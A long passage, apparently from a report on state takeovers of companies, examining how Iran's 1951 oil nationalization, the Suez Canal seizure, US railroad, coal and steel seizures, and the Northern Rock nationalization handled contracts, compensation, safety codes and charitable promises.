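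Article 2 required the Iranian government to remove "the former Anglo-Iranian Oil Company" immediately. If the company tried to delay by insisting on compensation first, the government could deposit up to 25% of current oil income, less production costs, in the Bank Melli or another bank that both sides accepted. For example, if the fields earned £10 million in a month and cost £2 million to run, the government could deposit at most £2 million. The money would stay in the bank as security until the two sides knew what Iran owed.

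Kazemi (1951), in *Communication from the Minister of Foreign Affairs of Iran*, told the International Court of Justice that article 2 made it "incumbent upon the Government" to deposit 25%. This made Iran's commitment sound firmer than it does in the embassy's translation, where the government "may deposit up to 25%," and only if the company is delaying the transfer.

The two sides discussed interim payments in June. As the company understood it, the finance minister wanted it to hand over all the proceeds of Iranian oil since 20 March, less expenses, with 25% going to a bank to cover the company's claims. The company refused and offered £10 million at once and £3 million a month from July, provided the government did not interfere with its operations during the talks. Each side was willing to let the other have some money in the meantime, but they could not agree on who would run the refinery.

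The deposit would have been poor security anyway, because it was to be 25% of Iran's oil income. Exports almost stopped that summer, after Anglo-Iranian withdrew its tankers and threatened to sue buyers, so there would have been little to deposit.

The nine articles also contain no rule about existing employment contracts. Kazemi, a minister, promised that foreign technicians would keep their posts, salaries and allowances, but the law did not require this. The British staff submitted their resignations together in late June. Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh still hoped to keep them on individual contracts with the new National Iranian Oil Company. He refused to hire them as a group through a foreign organization because he thought that would recreate the old company's power.

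### Setting one claim off against another

Article 3 required the government to examine "the lawful and rightful claims" of both sides and report to parliament, which would decide whether to approve the result. This laid the groundwork for deducting Iran's own claims from the compensation. In August 1951 Mossadegh wrote to Averell Harriman, the American president's envoy, that Iran would base payment on the company's share price or another agreed method, once experts had examined the claims and counterclaims.

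Iran's counterclaims went back decades. Its first concession, granted in 1901 to the investor William D'Arcy, entitled it to 16% of the profits. The Iranian oil company complained that Iran had received only 13%, that subsidiaries had paid nothing, and that the British had withheld royalties between 1916 and 1920 because saboteurs had cut a pipeline. The British company believed it had settled all earlier claims in 1933 by paying £1 million.

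A set-off can be worth a lot to the state. If the company's property was worth £100 million and Iran could prove that the company owed it £60 million in royalties, Iran would pay £40 million and both debts would be settled. Without the set-off, Iran would have to pay £100 million and then pursue the company abroad for the £60 million, and it might recover only part of that if the company were insolvent. The set-off lets the state collect its claim in full, ahead of the company's other unsecured creditors.

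The danger is that the state may decide for itself what its counterclaims are worth. Under article 3, the Iranian government would examine them, a board of mostly members of parliament would supervise, and parliament would approve the outcome. Britain argued in its submission to the International Court of Justice, *Memorial Submitted by the Government of the United Kingdom* (1951), that these arrangements made the law confiscatory. It also treated the 25% in article 2 as a sign of the most Iran would ever pay. The second argument was weak, because article 2 limited a deposit, not the compensation. But the objection to article 3 was reasonable, because nobody independent of Iran had a part in the decision.

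Chile took set-off much further in 1971, when its government deducted "excess profits" going back to 1955 from the compensation for American-owned copper mines. At the three largest mines, the deductions exceeded the value of the property, so by Chile's calculation the owners were owed nothing for them.

### Customers without their contracts

Article 7 protected existing buyers of oil from the Iranian fields. Each year they could buy, at current world prices, as much as they had bought annually between the beginning of 1948 and 20 March 1951. If they wanted more, they had priority over other buyers, other conditions being equal.

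This let existing customers keep buying oil but did not preserve their contracts. Suppose a refinery in Trieste had agreed in 1947 to buy 200,000 tons of oil a year from Anglo-Iranian until 1960, at £3 a ton, and the world price had since risen to £4.

| | Under its contract with Anglo-Iranian | Under article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 200,000 tons a year | Up to 200,000 tons a year, with priority for more |
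| Price | £600,000 a year | £800,000 a year |
| Duration | Until 1960 | Until parliament changes the law |
| If the refinery wants to buy elsewhere | It must still pay for the Iranian oil or owe damages | It can leave |
| If the oil does not arrive | It can claim damages from Anglo-Iranian | It has to take the matter up with Iran |

The refinery still had its contract with Anglo-Iranian. The company might supply the refinery from Kuwait instead, or argue that an event beyond its control excused it from delivering. Iran had not agreed to the £3 price and did not have to honor it.

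Iran had good reasons for this arrangement. It did not know the terms of many of the contracts, because the company had refused to reveal details such as how much oil it sold to the Royal Navy and at what price. Iranian officials believed that the British navy and air force got their oil at cost or even free. Taking over every contract, as Britain's electricity boards had done, would have committed Iran to those prices. Cancelling them all and offering the buyers nothing in their place would have sent the buyers to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Article 7 let the Royal Navy buy its usual quantity at the price everybody else paid.

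The plan assumed that the old customers would come back. Much of the oil had gone to Anglo-Iranian's own distribution network or to other big oil companies, which had their own concessions to protect and did not want Iran to succeed. Harriman urged Iran to sell through one large purchasing organization that had tankers and markets. Iran's negotiators replied that such a sales monopoly would put them back where they had started. They offered separate contracts to any company that wanted oil.

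Buyers who accepted risked a lawsuit, since Anglo-Iranian claimed that it still owned the oil. In January 1953 a court in Aden, then a British colony, agreed with the company about a cargo aboard the tanker *Rose Mary*. A few months later, a Tokyo court refused to let the company seize oil that a Japanese firm, Idemitsu, had bought from Iran. According to vLex's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha*, one argument in that case was that the nationalization law had naturally superseded the concession. Customers with a right under Article 7 to load oil in Iran therefore had no guarantee that they would own it when the ship reached another port.

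### The dispute over the 1933 concession

Under the D'Arcy concession, all the company's property in Iran would have passed to the government in 1961 without payment. Iran cancelled that concession in November 1932, and Britain took the matter to the League of Nations. The company and the government signed a new concession in April 1933. It covered a smaller area, gave Iran a royalty on each ton and a fifth of what the company distributed to shareholders, and ran until the end of 1993.

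The new concession strongly protected the company against the government. Under article 21, Iran could not annul the concession or alter it by legislation or any other official act. Article 22 sent all disputes to arbitration. Under article 26, the concession could end early only if the company gave it up or an arbitration tribunal annulled it. The tribunal could annul it only if the company went into liquidation or failed to pay an award within a month.

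Iran's main objection was that it had never freely agreed to the concession. British warships had come to the Persian Gulf in 1932, and Iran's parliament was not free at the time. Hassan Taqizadeh, the finance minister who had signed the concession, later told parliament that it would have made no difference if someone else had signed instead. Only the company could withdraw, on two years' notice. Iran also lost 32 years of full ownership after 1961. Iran estimated that the oil brought in about £200 million a year and that its own royalties and share of profits in 1950 were about £15 million.

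Iran also accused the company of breaking the agreement. The company had promised to gradually replace its foreign employees with Iranians, but the number of foreign employees had risen from 1,800 in 1933 to 4,200 by the late 1940s. More than 80% of the laborers lacked decent housing. According to Kazemi, the company paid £28 million in tax to Britain for 1948 and £1.4 million to Iran.

The British government replied that the Iranian parliament had ratified the concession and made it law. It said that Iran had accepted the payments for eighteen years, and that Iranian spokesmen had recognized the agreement as late as 1949. It argued that the company had relied on articles 21, 22 and 26 when it invested enormous sums, and had built an industry that could produce 35 million tons a year. Britain denied any breaches and said that Iran could have taken its complaints to arbitration but never had.

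Anglo-Iranian asked for arbitration on 8 May 1951. Letters in the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* pleadings show that Iran's finance minister refused twelve days later, arguing that nationalization was not a matter for arbitrators. Iran also distrusted arbitration under article 22 because a single foreign arbitrator could end up deciding everything, and it expected him to be open to British influence.

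Britain had the better argument about the contract's wording, and arbitrators could have heard Iran's complaints about both pressure and royalties. But Britain was poorly placed to defend the contract, because it was the company's main shareholder and one of its largest customers, and had sent its navy to the Gulf.

Kazemi also told the Court that Iran was not cancelling the 1933 agreement but nationalizing an industry, as Britain had repeatedly done, and that the owners and concession holders in Britain had had no right to complain. The distinction made little practical difference, because a company that cannot enter the oil fields cannot use a concession to drill. The real disagreement was over whether a state can override its own contracts by legislating in this way, and no court settled it in this case.

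### The ruling of the International Court

Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in May 1951. In July the Court indicated provisional measures to preserve the company's position while the case continued, but Iran did not comply.

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran had done so in a declaration it ratified in September 1932. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the judges concluded that the declaration covered only disputes about treaties Iran had accepted after that date. Britain therefore needed a later treaty. It argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain, because it had ended a dispute between the two governments at the League of Nations.

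The Court rejected this on 22 July 1952, describing the concession as "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation." Britain had not signed it, and neither government could demand anything from the other under it. The League's help in the negotiations did not change that.

Britain also argued that it could claim the benefit of a 1934 treaty in which Iran promised Denmark to treat Danes according to international law. Britain's own treaties with Iran, of 1857 and 1903, entitled British subjects to treatment as good as any other country's subjects received. But the claim depended on those treaties, which predated 1932. The Court decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. Its British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority.

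The British government had controlled Anglo-Iranian for decades but was not a party to its contract. The legal separation between a company and its shareholders usually protects shareholders, but here it prevented the British government from suing on the company's rights. The judges did not decide whether Iran had broken the concession or what it owed. The provisional measures lapsed the same day, and the company had to rely on negotiation and lawsuits over individual cargoes.

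### The 1954 settlement

American and British intelligence services helped organize the coup that removed Mossadegh in August 1953. Under a settlement that the next government reached in 1954, the National Iranian Oil Company kept formal ownership of the oil and the plants, but a consortium of foreign companies would run operations for 25 years, with options to renew, and share the profits equally with Iran. Anglo-Iranian, which soon renamed itself British Petroleum, received 40% of the consortium. American companies received another 40%, and Shell and a French company divided the rest.

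Iran agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £25 million in ten yearly installments. This sum settled both sides' claims after setting them off against each other, but it does not show how much the negotiators allowed for unpaid royalties. The company received far more from its new partners, who paid it about £32 million at the start and then 10 cents a barrel until they had paid $510 million.

The 1933 concession, which was to run until 1993, was not restored. Iran could say it had kept nationalization, and the company had lost its monopoly. But foreign companies again decided how much oil to produce and where to sell it, which Mossadegh had tried to prevent. Article 7 no longer mattered much to ordinary buyers, who went back to buying from the big oil companies.

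### The Suez Canal Company

Egypt's law of 26 July 1956, reproduced in CVCE's *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (2001), did take over a company's obligations, transferring all the "assets, rights and obligations" of the Suez Canal Company to the nation. Under the law, Egypt would pay shareholders the last price of their shares on the Paris stock exchange once it had received all the company's property. Employees kept their posts, but anyone who left without permission risked prison and the loss of their pension. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations added that the takeover did not affect Egypt's own commitments under the 1888 treaty on passage through the canal.

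Egypt could not carry out the whole transfer because much of the company's property was in Paris and London. Under the settlement of April 1958, printed in Hansard (1958), Egypt kept the liabilities inside Egypt, and the shareholders kept the foreign assets and the liabilities outside Egypt, including the company's bonds. A retired pilot living in Port Said and already drawing his pension from Egypt would continue to receive it from Egypt, while the company would pay one who had retired to Marseille before the takeover. Moving after the agreement did not change who had to pay.

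Egypt also agreed to pay £E28.3 million, about £29 million sterling. The company had continued to collect tolls in London and Paris after the takeover, and it kept the £E5.3 million from those tolls as the first installment. Viscount Hailsham, a British minister, could not tell the House of Lords how the total compared with the value of the assets Egypt had taken. He explained in Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement* that the two sides had negotiated the figure, "which seldom means an exact valuation."

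## Running a company without owning it, American seizures from 1917 to 1952

In a temporary seizure, the owners keep their company but cannot control how the government runs it. If a government manager sends out a train with bad brakes and passengers are injured, someone has to decide whether they can sue the company that owns the train.

### Railroads under the Director General

President Woodrow Wilson took over most American railroads on 28 December 1917, after wartime traffic had clogged them. William McAdoo ran them as Director General, and the railroads' managers had to cut their ties with the companies and work for him. Congress confirmed the arrangement in the Federal Control Act of March 1918.

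Section 10 of the Act kept carriers "while under Federal control" subject to the same laws and liabilities as before, except where these conflicted with the Act or a presidential order. Customers and workers could still sue, and a carrier could not avoid liability by arguing that it was now part of the government. But a creditor who won in court could not seize property under federal control.

The Act did not make clear who had to pay, because "carrier" could mean either the company or the railroad it owned. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company et al. v. Ault* (1921). Ault earned $2.50 a day, and the railroad owed him $50 in wages when he lost his job on 29 July 1918. Under an Arkansas law, a railroad that did not pay a dismissed worker within seven days had to keep paying his daily wage as a penalty until it paid what it owed. The Arkansas courts ordered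 both the company and the Director General to pay Ault the $50 and a $390 penalty.

Justice Louis Brandeis held that the company owed neither sum, because it had no control over the railroad or its workers when Ault lost his job. He read "carriers" in section 10 to mean the transportation systems, not the corporations that owned them. Responsibility therefore depended on when a claim arose. A farmer could sue the company if a train killed his cow in November 1917, before the government seized the railroads. If the train killed the cow in February 1918, he had to sue the Director General, and his damages came out of that railroad's receipts, which belonged to the United States during the seizure.

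The Director General accepted that he owed Ault his wages, but the Court held that he did not owe the penalty. Brandeis wrote that the government had agreed to obey the existing laws and to compensate people it harmed, but that it "did not undertake to punish itself." He did not believe that Congress meant to discipline railway employees with fines paid out of public funds. McAdoo had instead ordered punishment for the individuals responsible for willful violations.

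This matters for safety rules because many of them rely on fines. A private railroad that ignored a rule about brakes could owe a fine even if nobody got hurt. Under government control the rule still applied, but the railroad presumably owed nothing until somebody had an accident.

Some plaintiffs still tried to hold the owners responsible. In a North Carolina case, the trial judge told the jury that the government was merely renting the line, so the company that owned it was still liable for what happened there. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the government ran the railroad under a power like eminent domain, which lets a state take private property for public use, and the owner had not chosen the government as a tenant.

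The companies got their railroads back on 1 March 1920. Congress let people with claims from the period of federal control sue an agent named by the president, so a passenger hurt in 1919 could still sue after the Director General had gone.

### Frozen terms of employment in 1943

In the Second World War, the government seized plants mostly to end strikes. Nearly 500,000 coal miners stopped work in April 1943, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, and President Franklin Roosevelt seized the mines in May. In June the U.S. Congress (1943) passed the War Labor Disputes Act over his veto. The act let the president seize a plant or mine if a strike there would unduly delay the war effort. He had to return it within 60 days after it regained its earlier productive efficiency.

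Section 4 froze the terms of employment that were in effect at the time of the seizure. If a tank factory was paying its welders $1.20 an hour, the government had to keep paying them $1.20. Under section 5, the government agency running the factory or a majority of the workers could ask the National War Labor Board for a change, but the Act gave the owners no such right. The Board could order whatever it thought fair and reasonable, and the agency had to comply once the president approved.

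Organizing or financing a strike at a seized plant also became a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, but a worker who simply stopped working committed no offense.

A seizure could leave an owner paying for terms it had opposed, but in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay a small mining company about $2,200, the extra cost of obeying a War Labor Board order while the government held the mine.

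### The Krug-Lewis agreement

Soft-coal miners stopped work again on 1 April 1946, after the United Mine Workers union and the mine owners failed to agree on a new contract. President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the mines on 21 May. Eight days later, Interior Secretary Julius Krug and union president John L. Lewis signed an agreement at the White House. *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (Wieck, 1947) includes the text of the agreement and a chronology of the dispute.

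Unlike the railroads' managers, who had left their companies in 1918, the mine owners kept running their mines. In her introduction to Wieck's study, Mary van Kleeck described the federal administrator as "a kind of chief personnel manager" for the whole industry. The agreement applied only while the government held the mines. It carried forward the union's earlier contracts, raised pay by $1.85 a day, and added several promises the owners had refused to make.

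One was a safety code. The federal Bureau of Mines had inspectors but no legal power to enforce their recommendations, and until 1941 they could not enter a mine without the owner's consent. The agreement required the Bureau to write the code within about a month. The Coal Mines Administrator, the official in charge of the seized mines, then had to put it into effect, and he could discipline or replace the manager of a mine that broke it. The code had detailed articles on explosives, ventilation and coal dust, which made it far more specific than the general safety duty that Parliament gave Britain's National Coal Board the same year.

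Each mine would also have a safety committee chosen by the local union. If the committee believed there was an immediate danger and recommended taking the men out, the manager had to take them out. The administrator could cancel a committee's authority if he decided the committee was misusing it.

The agreement also created a welfare and retirement fund for sick, disabled and retired miners and the families of miners who had died. The mines had to pay 5 cents into the fund for every ton of coal. The next day, the owners protested that the agreement was unfair and ruinous. They objected especially to the compulsory code, the committees' powers and their lack of a say in running the fund.

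### How the code worked

The code took effect on 29 July 1946. A federal inspector who found a violation reported it to the mine's manager. If the manager did not correct it promptly, the inspector told the director of the Bureau of Mines, who investigated and reported to the Coal Mines Administrator. The manager could contest the charge, and the administrator then decided what to do. If an inspector found imminent and serious danger, he reported by telephone, and the administrator had to get the men out at once.

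The administrator was the "exclusive agency" for enforcing the code and was also responsible for maintaining coal production. His memorandum introducing the code listed the need for maximum production, consistent with reasonable safety, among the difficulties in writing it. He could suspend a rule at a particular mine to prevent "irreparable damage or great injustice" while the Bureau reviewed it. Mines also did not have to use equipment they could not buy, and shortages were common just after the war.

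Compliance was poor. Between the end of July and 25 March 1947, federal inspectors made 1,723 inspections and found 46,521 violations, or 27 per inspection, according to figures Lewis took from a letter by the Bureau's director. Only two mines complied fully. The count includes violations of every kind, and there is no earlier count under the same code, so it does not show whether the mines were getting safer.

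### The Centralia explosion

The No. 5 mine at Centralia, Illinois, was dangerous before the government seized it. According to Illinois Times, a state inspector sent report after report to the state's mines department in the months and years before the disaster, but the department only forwarded them to the company. In March 1946 the miners wrote to Governor Dwight Green. They asked him to "please save our lives" before there was a dust explosion, according to a newspaper report quoted in US Deadly Events' *blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*. Green later said an investigating committee had found the complaint exaggerated.

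Federal inspectors visited the mine twice in the six months before the explosion, the second time five days before it, and found serious violations on both visits, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015). Past Daily's *April 3, 1947* reprints Lewis's account of the November 1946 inspection report, which listed too much coal dust, too little air, and blasting while men were still underground, which state law prohibited.

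The danger of coal dust was well known, as was the remedy of covering it with rock dust, usually powdered limestone, to stop flames from travelling through it. At Centralia the company had spread rock dust on the main haulage routes, but not in the rooms where men dug coal or in the last 500 feet or more of the tunnels leading to them.

On 25 March 1947, near the end of the day shift, a badly prepared explosive charge ignited coal dust in the mine. Of the 142 men inside, 111 died, 65 from burns and blast injuries and 46 from poisonous gas. The United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion* reproduces a summary of the Bureau's investigation, which found that the dust and the blasting methods broke both Illinois law and the federal code. The explosion stopped when it reached the rock-dusted parts of the tunnels. Following the code might not have prevented the blast,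 but it would very probably have saved many of the men.

According to Lewis, Krug told a Senate committee that he had not enforced the code because the inspector had not reported an imminent danger. This was a poor defense, because imminent danger was the test for the emergency procedure, while the agreement required the administrator to get any violation corrected "with all reasonable dispatch," and he had had about four months since the November inspection.

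One of the company's officers said the company was working on the inspectors' recommendations but could not finish them all in a few days. A spokesman for Illinois mine owners said the six-day working week left too little time for safety maintenance. Neither excuse explains why conditions were still so bad after four months. Shortages probably do not explain it either, since the company had already obtained rock dust for its main tunnels.

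Some commentators blamed Lewis, who had received copies of the inspectors' reports and had not acted on them. He replied that he had shut the mines for 17 days that winter, hoping to negotiate better safety terms, until the courts forced the men back to work. But judging by Wieck's chronology of the dispute, the strike was mostly about pay, hours, vacation money and the welfare fund.

Even so, the seizure had weakened the miners' ability to protect themselves. A 1932 law largely prevented federal courts from stopping strikes. On 6 March 1947, less than three weeks before the explosion, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this law did not apply when the government was the miners' employer. It upheld a contempt ruling against the union and fined it $700,000. The safety committees could still take men out of a dangerous area, but Wieck noted that they were reluctant to decide a question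 as technical as whether a mine might explode.

### The promises the government kept

On 3 April, nine days after the explosion, Krug closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 men, because federal inspectors' reports showed dangerous conditions. The other 2,013 could reopen after a national mourning stoppage only if their managers certified that they had reviewed safety and found no imminent danger. Lewis wanted the government to close every mine that broke the code. Brinley (1967), in *Government and Labor*, concluded that both Lewis and Krug knew this was impossible. But the government could evidently close hundreds of mines, and it could have closed at least the worst ones earlier, using the same inspectors and much the same reports.

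The government did better with some of its other promises.

| Promise in the agreement | Who could settle a dispute about it | What happened by spring 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation pay for miners who had changed jobs during the year | An independent arbitrator | He ruled for the miners, and the government applied his ruling at all the mines |
| A survey of housing and medical care | Nobody outside the government | A team led by a Navy admiral completed it and reported serious deficiencies |
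| The welfare and retirement fund | Trustees, once appointed | The mines had paid in $13.5 million by February, but there were no trustees to spend it |
| The safety code | The Coal Mines Administrator | The code was in force, but almost every mine was breaking it |

The vacation pay dispute is the most useful comparison. A miner who had worked at a mine for six months and then left expected $50, half of the $100 annual payment. The government told mine managers not to pay, and the union objected. In August 1946 an arbitrator under the Illinois miners' contract ruled for the union, and by the end of October the government had applied his decision to the whole industry, over the owners' protests. The union could not take a complaint about a dusty mine to an arbitrator, because the code left its enforcement to the administrator.

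Centralia therefore supports the view that a government operator can adopt a stricter safety promise than the owners had made and still fail to keep it. It does not show that the government was a worse operator than the owners, because the company's managers ran the mine throughout and Illinois had failed to enforce its own law there before the seizure. The seizure gave the federal government more power to fix the problem, but the official who had to use that power would also have to answer for the lost coal production.

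Truman refused to dismiss Krug, according to the encyclopedia entry *Centralia Mine Disaster*.

### What survived the return to the owners

Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, so the government's power to run the mines ended six months later, on 30 June 1947. The Krug-Lewis agreement ended with it. Its safety code and welfare fund did not automatically bind the owners after that, so the union had to win them again in negotiations.

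During the talks in May, the owners wanted to relax the code, keep the payment to the fund at 5 cents a ton, and have at least an equal say in running the fund. The union wanted 10 cents and two-thirds of the trustees. Brinley found that the union won major concessions on safety and welfare in the 1947 contract. A student project for National History Day makes the stronger claim that the contract adopted the federal code and the funds.

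The welfare fund lasted. In March 1950 the owners agreed to raise their payments from 20 to 30 cents a ton, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*. The new rate was six times the one the government had accepted in 1946, when the owners called the whole agreement ruinous.

Once the government returned the mines to their owners, the code had no federal enforcer, because no administrator could replace a manager who ignored an inspector. In August 1947 Congress told the Bureau of Mines to inspect mines and report violations of the code to the states, but the law gave the Bureau no power to enforce the code and expired after a year. Federal inspectors could not close a dangerous mine until Congress passed another law in 1952. Until then, miners at a returned mine had to rely on their union contract and on state inspectors like those whose warnings had achieved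 nothing at Centralia.

### The steel mills in 1952

By 1952 the law that had allowed the coal seizures had expired. In April, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies kept their managers and their property, but they sued at once.

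The steel companies were particularly worried about what Sawyer might promise the workers. Their brief, reproduced by Lone Dissent, argued that no later court order could make up for employment terms "foisted upon them by Mr. Sawyer" or for the damage to their bargaining position. The coal owners' experience supported this argument. A company that gets its mill back can in theory cut wages to their old level, but its workers will probably strike if it tries.

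The Supreme Court ruled for the companies by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, on 2 June 1952. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills, and that he had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions for taking property under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law it has more recently threatened to use against Anthropic.

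Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will. The decision thus left room for future seizures under a statute, in which Congress could decide who would be responsible for wages, injuries and safety during the seizure, as it had tried to do for the railroads in 1918.

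Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for 53 days. Sawyer had not changed the employment terms, because the Supreme Court had barred him from doing so without the companies' agreement while it considered the case.

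## Promises to the public that were not ordinary contracts

Most people with claims in the takeovers described so far had given the company something in return. Suppliers had delivered parts, and banks had lent money. A company may also promise money or good behavior to people who have given it nothing, and these people have little to bargain with when the state becomes the owner. Northmoor's covenant to the village school and its pledge to test the river are promises of this kind.

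Few such promises have left a usable record, and those that have are not typical. Most assurances from a manager to his neighbors go unrecorded, but a charity with lawyers and friends in Parliament leaves court judgments and newspaper stories. The traceable cases are a handful from Britain and the United States, mostly from the 2008 financial crisis and mainly about money. Several were backed by a deed or a statute, unlike the river pledge, so they may overstate a voluntary pledge's prospects.

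### The Northern Rock covenant

Northern Rock was a building society, owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank with ordinary shareholders on 1 October 1997. The day before, it signed a deed of covenant promising a new charity, the Northern Rock Foundation, 5% of the bank's pre-tax profits every year. The money would mainly help disadvantaged people in North East England and Cumbria. In *Northern Rock Foundation History and Achievements*, a history the foundation commissioned, Robinson (2015) calls this generous and notes that no other building society did the same when it converted.

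The society's members accepted the plan when they voted to convert, although it reduced their share of the profits. The foundation paid nothing, but like Northmoor's village school, it could have sued to enforce the deed.

The foundation also held a special class of shares with no votes or dividends. 3BL Media (2007) reported that these would convert into 15% of the bank's ordinary shares if its ownership changed. If a buyer had paid £4 billion for the whole bank, for example, the foundation would have received £600 million, which it could have invested to fund grants indefinitely. The directors wanted this protection against takeover because the law shielded the new bank for only five years. The encyclopedia entry *Northern Rock plc* describes the arrangement as a "poison pill," a device that makes a company less attractive to a hostile buyer.

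The foundation at first expected about £9 million a year. It received £9.9 million for 1998 and £31.3 million for 2006, when the bank was growing fast. By mid-2007 the foundation's staff thought a takeover might bring it £1 billion.

### What article 6 removed

The covenant paid the foundation a share of the bank's profits, so the payments stopped when the profits did, before anyone cancelled the covenant. The foundation had about £32 million in reserve when the bank collapsed. It closed some of its grant programs and cut its staff by about half.

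The share takeover alone would have left the deed of covenant in force, so ministers had to end it by law. *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* moved the foundation's shares to the Treasury's nominee along with all the others. Immediately afterwards, article 6 converted each foundation share into one ordinary share and terminated the deed.

The conversion was supposed to make the foundation rich, but by the time it happened the state owned the shares. The founders may have meant the covenant to end on a takeover, with the 15% stake replacing the yearly income. In that case, article 6 ended the income as planned but gave the replacement to the Treasury.

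Article 6 also treated the conversion as following article 8.6 of the bank's articles of association, its internal constitution, "save that article 8.22 shall not apply." The Order does not reproduce or explain article 8.22. The drafters presumably thought it would give someone a right they did not want to honor, since otherwise they had no need to exclude it.

Ministers probably ended the covenant to protect the proceeds of a later sale. HM Treasury (2008) had justified public ownership partly by saying that the government would receive "the entire proceeds" when it sold the bank. It could not have done so if a charity still had a claim to 15% of the shares, and a buyer would have paid less for a bank that owed the charity 5% of its profits.

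As a shareholder, the foundation could apply for compensation. But the Treasury had said the valuer should ignore any value that depended on taxpayers' support, and the foundation's shares turned out to be worthless.

### What ministers put in its place

The government announced the takeover on 17 February, five days before the Order took effect. In the same announcement, it guaranteed the foundation at least £15 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Northern Rock would pay the money, and anyone who bought the bank during those years would have to accept the commitment as a condition of the sale. The bank's new board would also have to look for a long-term future for the foundation. The government did not mention in the announcement that the covenant was about to end.

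Robinson attributes the guarantee to public and private pressure. Many local charities depended on the foundation, in a region where the bank was about to cut jobs. Northern Rock's annual report for 2008 records the first £15 million and says the bank would donate the same amount in each of the next two years. The bank very probably made those two later payments. The foundation had received £192 million by September 2007, and three payments of £15 million would bring that to £237 million, close to the £235 million its chairman later gave as the bank's total contribution.

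For those three years the foundation did better than it would have under the covenant. The bank lost £1.4 billion before tax in 2008, so 5% of its profits would have been nothing. Over a longer period the exchange was much worse for the foundation, because it had given up a permanent share of any later profits for fixed payments that ended in 2010.

The foundation probably could not have sued for the £15 million. The Order contains no duty to pay it, and the annual report calls the payments donations. But ministers had made the promise publicly, in a region with many Labour voters and MPs, and breaking it within three years would have been embarrassing. Keeping it also cost little compared with the tens of billions of pounds that the state had lent to the bank or guaranteed.

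### The search for a long-term future

In January 2010 the government split the bank in two. The new Northern Rock plc took the branches and savings, and a second company, Northern Rock (Asset Management), kept most of the old mortgages. With the government's approval, the new bank promised the foundation 1% of its pre-tax profits until the end of 2012, a fifth of the old rate. But it had no profits to share, and lost about £200 million in 2010. The asset management company said it could not support the foundation, although the group it belonged to later made profits from the old loans.

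UK Financial Investments, which managed the state's bank holdings, had a duty to act commercially. Generosity to the foundation was hard to reconcile with that duty, because a buyer might otherwise have paid the Treasury the money it set aside for the charity. The organization's chief executive, Robin Budenberg, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he was comfortable having suggested an allowance for the foundation, because ignoring it would not have been right. The committee's chair then asked him for an example of his organization protecting the bank's commercial interests against the government's wishes.

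Virgin Money bought the new bank, Northern Rock plc, on 1 January 2012. According to the official announcement, *Chancellor announces sale of Northern Rock plc*, it committed to make no compulsory redundancies beyond those already announced for at least three years, and to extend support for the foundation by one year. Mark Hoban, a Treasury minister, pointed out to the Commons that the buyer had no obligation to go beyond 2012 (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Beith*, 2011). When a local MP asked for a "cast-iron guarantee" that the foundation would exist after 2013, Hoban answered that this was a matter for Virgin Money and the foundation (Parallel Parliament, *Northern Rock*, 2011).

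The extra year of the 1% covenant also produced nothing. Virgin Money gave £500,000 in 2013 and £1 million in 2014. In May 2014 it offered £1 million a year for five years if the foundation could raise £3 million a year from other local businesses. The trustees considered the offer seriously, but the foundation would have had to compete with the region's community foundations for donors, and the trustees and Virgin Money both concluded that it would not work.

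The trustees then asked the Chancellor, George Osborne, for a share of the profits the state was making on the old mortgages. He refused, and in September 2014 they announced that they would prepare to close. He did give £4 million from fines on banks to a new charity, the Virgin Money Foundation, for projects in the North East. *Northern Rock Foundation* (Anderson, 2015), a parliamentary motion from July 2015, again drew attention to the trustees' request, but closure was already under way, and Robinson expected it to be complete in 2016.

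The law therefore removed an enforceable promise with no end date. Political pressure restored £45 million of income. After that, the bank's new owner gave the foundation only £1.5 million, less than a twentieth of what the covenant had been worth in 2006 alone. The trustees made the later money last because they had saved during the good years. By the end of 2014, the foundation had awarded about £225 million in grants.

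### Pledges by a state-owned bank

Northern Rock also made new promises while the state owned it, and these were closer to Northmoor's river pledge than the covenant was. Other banks feared that savers would move their money to a competitor with a government guarantee, so in 2008 Northern Rock published a "competitive framework," which it described as self-imposed. It promised to hold no more than 1.5% of British retail deposits and make no more than 2.5% of new mortgages in any year. It also promised to stay out of the top three places in the main savings-rate tables during 2008 and not to mention government ownership in its marketing.

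The promise about deposits became hard to keep in September 2008, when other banks were in danger and savers wanted somewhere safe. Northern Rock's savings balances grew by £9.2 billion over the year, to £19.6 billion. According to its annual report, the bank took several actions to stay within its limits as the money came in. It turned away business, which a bank trying to rebuild its funding would not ordinarily do.

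This is some evidence that a state-owned company can keep a voluntary pledge under pressure. But the evidence comes from the bank itself, and the pledge had powerful supporters. Rival banks would have complained if Northern Rock had broken it, and the bank was receiving state aid, which European Union rules restricted. Savers who got lower interest rates because of the limits had no reason to defend them.

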